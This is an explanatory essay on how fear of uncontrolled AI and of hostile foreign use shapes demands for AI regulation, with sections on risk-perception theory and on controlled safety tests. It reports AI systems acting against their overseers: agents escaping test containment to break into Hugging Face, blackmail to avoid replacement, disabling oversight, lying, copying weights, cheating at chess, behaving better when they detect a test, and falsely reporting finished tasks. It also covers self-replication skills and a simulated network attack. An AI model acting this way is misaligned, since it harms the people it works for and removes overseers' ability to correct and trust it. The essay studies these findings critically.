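# How fear of uncontrolled AI and of hostile foreign use drives demands for regulation

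## The two fears and the rules they are used to justify

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) through laws, official orders and agreed standards that try to direct how companies build and use AI systems. Much of this regulation deals with familiar matters such as privacy, discrimination in hiring or faked images. A newer part deals with the most capable systems, and its supporters often cite two fears. They fear that AI systems will escape human control, and that hostile states, or groups working for them, will use AI systems to do harm.

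Both fears appear in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), an account of the US Congress in early December 2026. AI systems had carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, and senators had just questioned the head of the chipmaker Nvidia about whether powerful chips might reach Beijing. Advocacy groups, technical experts and some company leaders were urging Congress to intervene, but it had not agreed on what to do.

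News coverage often takes for granted that these two fears lead people to demand rules and that the rules then follow. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill. The senators already had the bill, so panic may have improved its chances of a vote without being the reason anyone wrote it.

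### Loss of control

Loss of control, or AI "going rogue" in everyday speech, is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, defines it more strictly as a system operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The report also distinguishes an active form, in which the system itself undermines oversight, from a passive form, in which people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually lose control. Calls for rules on the most capable systems mostly concern the active form. According to the report, the active form can occur only if a system has the ability to undermine control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gives it the access and opportunity to do so.

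The best-known example dates from July 2026 and involves AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing how well its agents could exploit weaknesses in software and had meant to keep them off the internet. The agents got online anyway and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, largely to find answers to their test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a "warning shot" and refers to "dangerous actions that no human directed". Two independent research firms published their own reports on the incident the same day (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

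Whether this was loss of control depends on the definition. For some days nobody was directing the agents to do what they did, and the people responsible for security did not understand what was happening. That fits the everyday sense of the term but not the stricter one, because OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July and later quarantined the model mainly responsible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges that current systems lack the capabilities for loss of control, but its evidence ends in December 2025, before these events. Much of the disagreement over how well founded this fear is comes from people using different definitions.

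### Use by hostile foreign actors

Malicious use, or misuse, is the deliberate use of an AI system by people to cause harm, for example in cyberattacks or weapons development. Much of it is ordinary crime, but the fear discussed here is of misuse by a hostile foreign actor, meaning a foreign government, or a group working for one, that acts against the country whose rules are under discussion. Which actors count as hostile depends on the country, so in a debate in Beijing the hostile actor may well be American.

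The standard example comes from Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude. Its *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002. The attackers used Claude against about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and other fields, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reveals first reported ‘AI-orchestrated cyber espionage’ campaign using Claude* (2025), which refers to "alleged" state-sponsored hackers. The word "alleged" is fair, because a company can observe what an account does on its own service but can only infer who is behind the account and who pays them.

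### Where the fears meet, and why the remedies differ

The espionage case also shows how the two fears overlap. The attackers had the AI carry out reconnaissance, write exploit code, and extract data, all with minimal human involvement. The more steps an agent takes by itself, the less its operators supervise it, and a state's agent could exceed its orders just as a company's can.

The two fears also overlap when someone steals a model. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, can run the model elsewhere. The developer loses control of that copy to the thief, who can try to remove its safeguards, and can no longer recall it or monitor its use. The fears overlap again if someone deliberately instructs a system to undermine human control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as possible but states that nobody knows how common the motive is.

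The two fears call for different remedies. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (July 2026) described a proposal to let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down an AI model in certain emergencies. Its sponsor, the California Democrat Ted Lieu, said the bill was needed to prevent "catastrophic harm". A shutdown order suits an agent running on an American company's own computers, but it is of little use against a stolen copy on a server abroad or a model that a foreign state has trained for itself. For those cases governments turn to security standards for model weights, checks on who is buying access, and export controls, which require a licence to sell advanced chips or other technology abroad. Export controls would not have stopped OpenAI's agents, which were already inside an American company.

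Rules against hostile foreign use mostly bind domestic companies, because the law can compel a developer but not a foreign intelligence service. Lawmakers adopt them in the hope of denying foreign adversaries the means to do harm. The two fears can also lead to opposite demands. A person afraid of runaway systems may want everyone to slow down, while a person afraid of a rival state may want their own country to hurry.

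Some measures address both fears. Incident reporting, which would require developers to tell a public authority about dangerous events involving their systems, could cover both OpenAI's agents and the spies in the Anthropic case. So could regular testing by outsiders. AP lists both measures among the leading proposals in Congress. Such a clause would look much the same whichever fear prompted it, which makes it harder to work out what moved a law's sponsors.

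### Which systems, and how much harm

Most of these proposals concern frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. That definition is hard to write into a statute, so drafters look for something measurable, such as the computing power used in training or the size of the company. The proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would set the training threshold at 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, adjusted annually, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026). Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's note on a draft that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress, describes a framework limited to developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion.

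Neither computing power nor revenue measures how dangerous a model is. A developer can at least calculate how much computing power a model used before releasing it, but more and more models will exceed a fixed threshold as computing gets cheaper. A revenue test would miss a small firm with a dangerous model.

Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large harm, which drafters also prefer to define with numbers. Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, so a single test covers both misuse and loss of control. Baker Botts adds that none of the incidents disclosed by the leading laboratories has reached that size. Supporters of such rules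 are therefore arguing from forecasts and smaller events. That does not make them wrong, but it leaves a lot of room for perception to influence how people judge the risk.

### Four links between danger and law

The claim that fear produces regulation is really four claims in a row, and different evidence bears on each.

| Link | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| A danger exists | Theory, controlled tests, incidents, threat reports |
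| People perceive it | Polls of the public, surveys of experts and officials |
| Perception produces demand for rules | Theories of regulation, survey experiments, polls that ask about both fear and rules |
| Demand affects the date and content of rules | Dates of laws set against dates of events, wording of laws, evidence for other causes |

An exaggerated fear can produce a law, and a real danger can go unnoticed for years. Policymakers often have to act before anyone can tell whether a danger is real or exaggerated. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma", in which early action may be useless or harmful and waiting for proof may leave people exposed.

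There is solid empirical work on AI and cybersecurity, but the case for dangers that depend on future capabilities rests largely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) likewise places misuse and crime among the risks that are already more visible in incidents. It draws on an incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The monitor collects news reports, so its counts partly reflect public attention and what journalists find worth covering, as well as the level of danger.

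Risk perception is a person's judgement of how likely and how serious a danger is, as distinct from its measured size. Often no such measurement exists. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at 1 in 4, which is an informed perception rather than a measurement.

Salience, by contrast, is how high people rank an issue among the problems they want government to deal with. A voter may think AI extremely dangerous and still vote on the price of electricity. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a briefing by another law firm, says concerns about AI played a major role in the November 2026 congressional elections. But the exit poll it cites grouped AI with data centres, and the first priority on the briefing's list is their energy and environmental impact. AI could therefore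 have been salient because of data centres rather than because voters feared rogue agents or foreign hackers.

Correlations are most likely to mislead when they are used to argue that fear of AI leads people to demand regulation. People who distrust large technology companies may both fear AI and favour regulating it, so a poll that finds the two attitudes together cannot show that one caused the other. A survey experiment gives randomly chosen groups different texts or options, which lets researchers attribute differences in their answers to what they were shown. But it still measures only answers on a questionnaire, not whether people would vote on the issue or call a senator's office.

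Dates alone are weak evidence for the last link. Roll Call's story on the shutdown bill appeared on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. Legislators rarely write a bill in two days, so the disclosure may not have prompted this one, although the order of events suggests a focusing event, a sudden, visible harm that draws public and official attention to a problem. Strong demand can also produce no law for a while. Crowell & Moring expects divided government in Washington to leave the scope and timing of any legislation uncertain.

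### Who makes the rules

In the United States, Congress passes federal statutes and the president can veto them. The president can also direct federal agencies through executive orders, but these bind companies only where the Constitution or an existing statute gives the government that power, as it does over exports. Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, ruled out mandatory licensing of new models before release. Several states have passed their own laws. Congress could override these through pre-emption, but its members have not agreed on whether to do so. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but Donald Trump, who favours "self-policing" by the industry, will still be able to veto its bills.

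The European Commission proposes EU laws, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, adopt them. The AI Act of 2024 applies directly in every member state, and the Commission supervises the developers of general-purpose models. The Union can require a company to secure its models, but national security, including counter-espionage, is the responsibility of the member states.

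The United Kingdom has no general AI statute. Regulators apply existing law in their own fields, and the government's AI Security Institute tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. Parliament could pass a general statute, and a government with a majority largely controls what comes to a vote.

In China, the National People's Congress and its standing committee pass laws, the State Council issues regulations, and ministries and agencies issue binding measures. The Cyberspace Administration of China has been the most active agency on AI. The Communist Party sets the direction for all of these bodies. Since voters do not choose national rule-makers in competitive elections, a path from public fear to law is much harder to trace there, though officials have their own fears.

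All four jurisdictions can make binding law, which lets a public authority enforce compliance through fines, court orders or prison. A voluntary commitment depends on the company's willingness to keep it and on the embarrassment of being caught breaking it. Much current practice is voluntary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counted twelve companies that published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of their most capable models in 2025, while only a few jurisdictions had begun to make such practices legal requirements.

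The accord that Trump signed in September 2026 with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia is voluntary. It relies on internal and external auditors to assess safety and does not rule out later regulation. It may equally be a first step towards a statute or a way to answer public demand without one.

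## Theories of how fear of a technology leads to regulation

Scholars developed most of their theories about fear and regulation between the 1970s and about 2000, largely by studying nuclear power, chemical waste and natural disasters. The theories differ over whether public fear matters much, who stirs it up, and how it leads to law. The accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, is useful for comparing them because it did very little physical harm but had large consequences.

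### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, one of the two reactors at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania lost cooling water through a valve that had stuck open, and operators who misread their instruments made the accident worse. About half the core melted, but the containment building held. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimates that the roughly two million people in the area received an average dose of about 1 millirem, less than a chest X-ray gives. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) judged in *The Social Amplification of Risk* that the release was unlikely to kill anyone.

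People near the plant could not have known this. Two days after the accident, the governor advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave, and well over 100,000 people left. A report that a hydrogen bubble could blow the head off the reactor caused alarm around the world, although the reactor contained too little oxygen for such an explosion.

After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued no new operating licences for about a year. It then required better training for operators, improved control rooms, and emergency plans for the area around each plant. The accident also hardened opposition to nuclear power, but it did not by itself end reactor building in the United States. Utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors by 1978, because costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected.

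### Why a small harm can cause a large fear

The psychologist Paul Slovic summarised a decade of surveys in *Perception of risk* (1987). In one of these, students, members of the League of Women Voters, members of a business club and professional risk experts rated thirty activities and technologies on nine characteristics, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily. Nuclear power scored at or near the extreme on every undesirable characteristic. The students and the League members ranked it the riskiest of the thirty. The experts ranked it twentieth, and their rankings overall were closer to the number of deaths per year.

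Ratings like these overlap, since people who call a hazard uncontrollable usually also call it catastrophic. Slovic used factor analysis, a statistical method that reduces many overlapping ratings to a few dimensions, and found two main ones. "Dread" combines lack of control, catastrophic potential, fatal consequences and an unfair spread of risks and benefits. "Unknown" risk describes hazards that are new, hard to observe, poorly understood or slow to show their effects. The more dread a hazard aroused, the more people wanted strict regulation of it. This correlation is between average ratings of different hazards, so it does not show that a frightened individual wants stricter rules than a calm one.

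Loss of control over AI scores high on both of Slovic's dimensions, dread and unfamiliarity, almost by definition. Hostile foreign use is more mixed because it includes familiar threats, such as spying and hacking, as well as unfamiliar ones, such as an AI-designed pathogen. Slovic's findings imply that people will want stricter rules against loss of control than against familiar AI harms such as fraud, even though fraud already has many victims.

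Some accidents become world news while others are soon forgotten. Dread does not explain this difference, which Kasperson and colleagues, including Slovic, trace to what happens to information on its way to the public. Scientists, journalists, agencies, activists and groups of friends each pass on some signals about a risk, drop others and add their own interpretation. Fear tends to grow when there is a lot of information, when experts dispute it, and when it is presented dramatically and calls up powerful images such as mushroom clouds. Jagiello and Hills (2018) cite an experiment by Moussaïd and colleagues in which people passed a message on a controversial topic along a chain, and the risk it conveyed grew along the way.

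In this framework, public reaction also depends on an event's "signal value", meaning what the event suggests about the future. A train wreck that kills many people may cause less wider alarm than a small accident in a reactor or gene laboratory, because people believe they understand trains, while the small accident suggests that the people in charge do not understand their own system and that worse may follow. The effects then spread to others who had no part in the event. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin cheese, sales fell by more than a quarter worldwide, including for French producers who had at first welcomed their rivals' trouble. Similarly, an accident at one AI company could lead to regulation of all of them.

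The public can fear a danger too little as well as too much. Kasperson and colleagues list smoking, indoor radon and driving without a seat belt as dangers that the public underestimates. In *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation* (2012), Kasperson still describes low-level radiation as a typical case of the opposite, a risk that experts consider minor but that alarms the public.

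For AI, the framework implies that an incident that does little damage but suggests developers do not understand their systems will produce more demand for rules than a more damaging incident of a familiar kind. This prediction is easy to defend after the fact, whatever happens, because researchers can call any strong reaction amplification and any weak one attenuation. To test it fairly, they would have to rate each incident's signal value before looking at how people reacted.

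### Who spreads the fear

Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, start from the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. They add two social reasons why alarm spreads. People who know little about a risk may sensibly treat other people's apparent belief as evidence, and people who privately doubt the alarm may still go along with it to win approval or avoid criticism. The two often reinforce each other after a striking event, making the alarm more believable and socially riskier to dispute, a process Kuran and Sunstein call an availability cascade.

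They illustrate it with an imagined resident of Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, built around a chemical dump. At first she and other sceptics think the press is overreacting. As the weeks pass, she meets fewer sceptics and reads fewer cautious articles. She begins to wonder whether she has missed something obvious and eventually joins in the alarm, so the remaining sceptics have one fewer person who agrees with them.

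Some people, known as "availability entrepreneurs", try to start cascades by publicising selected incidents. They may work for companies, governments or news outlets as well as campaign groups. After 1979, opponents of nuclear power could warn of "another Three Mile Island" and everyone would know what they meant. Kuran and Sunstein think that many availability entrepreneurs, perhaps most, believe their own warnings, and that their campaigns can alert the public to a real problem.

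In one common pattern, a group supplies information to members of Congress, who hold hearings. Journalists report on the hearings, citizens write and phone, and a law follows that gives the group new occasions to raise the alarm. Fear is then both a cause of the law and partly a result of the campaign for it, and a poll taken late in the process cannot separate the two roles. Anthropic has publicised an espionage case and shared a draft bill with Congress, which fits the pattern, but a company that was simply worried might do the same.

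Scholars disagree about whether amplified fear is a mistake. Kasperson and colleagues reject the distinction between "true" and "distorted" risk. They see amplification as partly a correction, because technical analysis leaves out lost trust and other indirect harms. Kuran and Sunstein think cascades can mislead a whole society and produce wasteful laws, so they want to shield civil servants from mass pressure. For AI, the answer depends on whether small incidents are good evidence about much larger ones, which researchers dispute.

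If cascades drive AI policy, public expressions of doubt should become rarer after a widely reported incident, and people should sound more alarmed in public than in anonymous answers.

### From attention to law

In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland compared how earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents changed what Congress discussed. He defined a "focusing event" as a sudden and fairly rare event that does harm, or reveals the possibility of greater harm, to an identifiable place or group. Policymakers and the public must also learn of it at almost the same time, which leaves officials and companies little chance to prepare their version of events. Birkland also found that the effect depends on who is already organised to press for new policy. Earthquake scientists and engineers were ready to do so after an earthquake, while hurricanes had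 fewer such advocates.

*Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, an encyclopedia article on focusing events, adds that not every sudden harm becomes one. Policy changes only if people notice the failures that an event exposed and learn from them. For example, the Three Mile Island accident showed that operators had misunderstood their instruments and that local officials had no adequate evacuation plans, and the new rules addressed both problems. If AI incidents work the same way, congressional hearings on AI should increase after a major incident and examine the specific failure, such as weak containment of AI agents during tests.

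John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) helps explain why attention to a problem often leads to no change in policy. As DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis recount in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, Kingdon described three largely independent "streams": the problems that compete for policymakers' attention, the ideas and proposals that specialists develop, and political conditions such as the public mood. Occasionally a "policy window" opens, and people whom Kingdon calls policy entrepreneurs can join the three. They put time and money into a proposal in the hope that a window will open. Anyone who misses a window has to wait for the next one, according to the textbook chapter *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity*.

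Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) stress that Kingdon rejected the idea that officials first notice a problem, then collect possible solutions and choose the best. The solution often exists first, and its supporters look for a problem to attach it to. Attention can also shift dramatically without a change in policy, because policy changes only when policymakers are both willing and able to act.

After Three Mile Island, policymakers adopted some proposals, such as better training, but rejected others. President Carter's commission of inquiry wanted a single administrator to replace the regulator's five commissioners, but Carter and Congress kept all five. Opponents of nuclear power wanted a halt to new construction permits, but the House of Representatives voted it down later that year. Public alarm was the same for all of these proposals, so it cannot explain why only some were adopted. For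 this reason, Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) treats adoption as a separate step, in which policymakers still have to choose a proposal over its alternatives.

On Kingdon's account, a law that follows an AI incident will consist mostly of provisions written before the incident. The incident would then explain the law's timing far better than its contents. The framework's weakness is that scholars use Kingdon's terms without shared definitions, according to an earlier review cited by DeLeo and colleagues. DeLeo and colleagues also counted 334 articles from 2014 to 2022 that applied the framework. Most were on health, governance or the environment, so the framework has little track record on new technology.

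### When leaders declare a threat

Public fear has a smaller role in securitization theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in *Security* (1998). In this theory, a leader or someone else with authority presents an issue as a threat to the survival of a state, a people or something else the audience values, and claims that the threat justifies exceptional measures, such as secrecy or emergency powers. Securitization succeeds only if the audience accepts the claim, and it can succeed whether or not the threat is real.

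Three Mile Island does not fit this theory well. President Carter visited the plant and appointed a commission, and regulators wrote their new rules through ordinary procedures. In July 1979 he called the energy crisis "a clear and present danger to our nation", but he meant the danger of depending on foreign oil, which was a reason to keep reactors running.

A president who convinces the public that a rival's AI threatens the nation could likewise use that belief to restrict exports, or to free domestic developers from rules that slow them down. Securitization therefore implies more about the form of AI policy than about how strict it will be. Where leaders convince the public of the threat, they can be expected to act through executive orders, emergency powers and secret programmes more often than through ordinary legislation.

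### Whether public fear matters at all

Christopher Hood, Henry Rothstein and Robert Baldwin were less sure that fear drives regulation. *The Government of Risk* (2001) compared nine sets of rules in Britain, covering risks such as dangerous dogs, radon in homes and pesticides in food, and tested three explanations for them. Governments may step in where markets fail because people cannot easily find out about a risk, avoid it, insure against it or sue over it. Governments may also follow public opinion, as Parliament appeared to do in 1991 when it rushed through a law on dangerous dogs after a series of reported attacks. Or they may serve organised interests, including the companies they regulate. None of the three explanations accounted for all nine cases.

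Three Mile Island fits all three explanations, so we cannot tell from it which one mattered. The plant's neighbours could not inspect the reactor, and federal law limited the damages they could recover from the industry. Much of the public wanted action. The utilities also had reason to raise standards, since another accident at any plant would hurt them all, and in 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to do so.

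Measures that most voters want and large developers oppose can help show whether public opinion or organised interests decide the content of AI laws. Such measures should become law if public opinion decides, and should be dropped or weakened before a bill passes if organised interests do.

### Where the theories fit AI badly

Much of this work tries to explain why ordinary people fear what experts consider safe. With AI, some of the loudest warnings come from experts, including people who build the systems. Neri and Cozman (2020), in *The role of experts in the public perception of risk of artificial intelligence*, applied the social amplification framework to Twitter posts from 2007 to 2018. The posts mostly linked the risk of AI to threats to human existence. Public statements by experts, rather than a disaster, made that link popular from late 2014. The original framework starts from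 a "risk event", but amplification can evidently begin without an accident. The data predate the agent incidents of 2026, which may have changed what people react to.

The idea of focusing events also fits AI awkwardly, because anyone can see an oil spill, but outsiders often learn of an AI incident only when a company discloses it. Anthropic had known about the espionage operation for roughly two months when it told the public. A company in that position can choose when to disclose the incident and give the first account of it, an advantage that Birkland's definition of a focusing event rules out.

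Some of these theories are harder to apply to China. Kuran and Sunstein wrote about democracies, and DeLeo and colleagues describe the use of Kingdon's framework in authoritarian systems as a recent extension. Securitization is easier to apply there because the audience need not be voters. Jinghan Zeng (2021) argued in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* that the central government used the language of security to win over local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public to its plans for AI. Leaders there used talk of a threat to promote the technology, whereas in the usual account fear leads to restraint.

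| Theory | Prediction about AI | Finding that would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Dread and unfamiliarity (Slovic) | People want stricter rules against loss of control than against familiar AI harms | Support for strict rules is as high or higher for fraud and other familiar harms |
| Social amplification (Kasperson and colleagues) | Incidents with high signal value produce more demand for rules than costlier, familiar ones | Demand follows the amount of damage |
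| Availability cascades (Kuran and Sunstein) | Public doubt thins out after an incident, and people sound more alarmed in public than in private | Open dissent holds steady, and anonymous answers match public ones |
| Focusing events (Birkland) | Hearings increase after an incident and examine the failure it exposed | Hearings do not increase, or they ignore that failure |
| Problems, policies and politics (Kingdon) | Laws passed after an incident consist mostly of older proposals | Most provisions are new and respond to the incident |
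| Securitization (Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde) | Where audiences accept AI as a threat to survival, leaders act through exceptional measures | Audiences accept the threat, but policy still goes through ordinary legislation |
| Public opinion as the driver of risk rules (one of three explanations in Hood, Rothstein and Baldwin) | Laws include measures that voters want and large developers oppose | Such measures regularly drop out before laws pass |

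## Controlled tests of loss of control and of misuse

Theories of fear and regulation do not establish whether the danger people fear is real. For advanced AI, much of the evidence comes from controlled tests, in which researchers give a model a task in a simulated setting or compare how people perform with and without a model's help. Governments cite the results. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) summarised two years of its tests in December 2025, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* presented them as "hard numbers" for a debate often driven by speculation.

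*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a model's capability (what it can do) from its propensity (what it tends to do without instructions). Misuse requires only capability, since the attacker supplies the intention, but active loss of control also requires propensity. Propensity is much harder to test, because researchers have to create an opportunity for bad behaviour without prompting it.

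### Blackmail and scheming

The best-known test of propensity is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). The researchers gave 16 models from several developers the role of an assistant with access to a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model. Claude Opus 4, then Anthropic's most capable model, threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs. Blackmail almost disappeared when the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict between the model's goal and the company's.

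The 96% blackmail rate comes from a single scenario designed to produce blackmail. As Summerfield and colleagues point out, the Anthropic researchers acknowledged that their scenario ruled out other ways of meeting the goal and put strong pressure on the model. The figure is therefore very weak evidence of how often an AI assistant in ordinary office use would blackmail anyone.

In another version, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. It produced blackmail in about 55% of runs when it wrote that the situation was real, and in about 6.5% when it wrote that it was in a test. This could mean that tests understate bad behaviour. But the researchers did not assign these conclusions at random, so the two sets of runs may have differed in other ways.

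Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI models for deception, studies what it calls "scheming", a model's covert and strategic pursuit of goals its developers do not want. In one of its earlier tests, researchers told a model to make public transport more efficient at all costs. The model then came across information that its developers wanted something else. Some models responded by disabling a simulated oversight mechanism, and some made false statements about it when questioned. In one run, a model copied to another server what researchers had presented as its own weights.

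In September 2025 Apollo and OpenAI published a study of whether training could reduce such behaviour. They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about a set of rules against deception before acting. They then measured how often the models took covert actions in a range of simulated settings, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. The rate fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

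Part of this large apparent improvement may be good behaviour under observation, which might not last in ordinary use, because the models could sometimes tell that they were being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reproduces some of the reasoning that o3 wrote out before answering. In one test, where a high score could lead the developer to remove some of the model's abilities, o3 wrote that the task might be a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). In another, made up of unrealistic tasks, it again suspected a test. Apollo and OpenAI found that their training made such remarks more common, and that the models were less likely to take covert actions when they recognised a test.

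### Whether a model can copy itself

Developers could find it very hard to shut down a model able to copy itself across the internet. AISI's *RepliBench* (2025) tests the skills this would require. A model would have to obtain its own weights, install them on other computers, find the money or computing power to run the copies, and keep them running while people tried to stop them. AISI wrote 20 families of tasks covering these skills, using simulated versions of outside services where possible.

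The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 of the 20 when AISI used only the hardest versions. A task counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. This standard is generous, because a model that succeeds only 7% of the time has about an even chance of meeting it, but it may still be right for a system that can keep trying. The models were good at renting computing power and handling cryptocurrency, but they failed banks' identity checks and struggled to keep copies running.

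AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models' success rate on its self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. But according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, AISI described models as "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions", partly because they had trouble getting access to new computers and keeping it. AISI had seen no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

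The tests also examine each skill separately, and AISI does not claim that a model that passed all of them could carry out the whole process. They are more useful for ruling out the danger, since a model that cannot do the parts probably cannot do the whole. As scores rise, developers lose that reassurance, but a high score does not prove that a model could escape. The scores may also be too low, because some models reported completing tasks they had not attempted and others stopped after noticing that the setting was simulated.

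### The dispute over contrived tests

Summerfield and colleagues, who also work at AISI, compare research on scheming to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Early reports were exciting. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, and found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted the right signs. Much of the rest looked like quasi-random signing for food or tickles. Funding for the field collapsed after he published his results.

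Summerfield and colleagues think scheming research relies too much on anecdotes of this kind. In one widely repeated story, GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and falsely told him it was blind so that he would solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model.

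They also object that many studies lack a proper comparison. In a study of "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and it did. The simplest explanation is that models follow instructions. Similarly, a model told both to finish a set of problems and to shut itself down has conflicting instructions, so it may sometimes keep working. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same conflict in a harmless scenario, such as telling a model to recommend one dessert but also that another is better. If the model is just as inconsistent there, the shutdown result provides little evidence of a desire to survive.

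An underlying theoretical problem is that researchers have not agreed on what would count as evidence of scheming rather than obedience or error. Summerfield and colleagues also criticise the language of many papers, in which models "pretend" or "understand that they are scheming". They compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without being one. They do not rule out scheming, and they accept some findings, including that o3 often cheated at chess, trying to rewrite the board in 74% of games. But they suspect that researchers who are already worried tend to read too much into ambiguous results. They also note that others drop the researchers' caveats when citing the work, which is one way fear grows, according to the theory of social amplification.

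One defence of these studies is that many set out only to show that a behaviour can occur. A study of simulated insider trading presented its result as an "existence proof" and made no attempt to estimate how common the behaviour would be. That is reasonable, since a rare failure can matter a lot in a system that millions of people use, but it does not justify citing the result as a measure of how likely the danger is.

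Another reply is that it makes little difference whether a model is playing a part, because a company whose AI agent emails a threat to an employee has a problem either way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly defines deception by its effect, as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, without assuming that the system has any inner experience. This reply answers the complaint about language fairly well, but not the complaint about contrived stories, because a model may play a part only when someone has written one for it.

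*RepliBench*, by other researchers at AISI, takes a more alarmed view of the same literature and concludes that the main barriers to models escaping human control may be their capabilities rather than their motivations. That goes further than the tests support, because several studies gave the model a goal and told it that nothing else mattered. But later work has answered some of the criticisms. Apollo and OpenAI compared the same models before and after training in many settings, which is much better evidence than a single striking transcript. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents also broke into Hugging Face's real systems without being prompted by a story about blackmail or replacement.

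The criticism mainly weakens the percentages. The tests still show that developers' training does not reliably prevent harmful behaviour under pressure, which is a good reason to keep testing. But legislators cannot use them to estimate how likely that behaviour is in ordinary use.

### A simulated attack on a company network

Tests of misuse avoid most of this dispute because researchers can tell the model to attack. AISI's main test of this kind, "The Last Ones", simulates a company's network. The model has to steal data from a protected internal database by finding weaknesses, taking passwords and moving from one machine to another. The attack has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones for scoring, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

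In April 2026 AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model was the first to complete the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. On shorter expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. AISI expected better results with more computing power because the model was still making progress when it reached its computing limit.

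The simulated company was an easy target because nobody was defending the network and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off an alarm. The model also started with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to obtain. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once someone had given it access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model also failed to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial equipment, although it got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network. TokenFeed's unsigned article *An AI just passed every cyberattack test Britain could design* reports that a later version of the model did better, succeeding in 6 of 10 attempts on the first simulation and 3 of 10 on Cooling Tower.

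AI systems improved so quickly that expert assessments became outdated within months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, found that AI systems could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks because they lost track of what they were doing and failed to recover from simple errors. Two months later, a model had completed a 32-step attack, though in fewer than half of its attempts.

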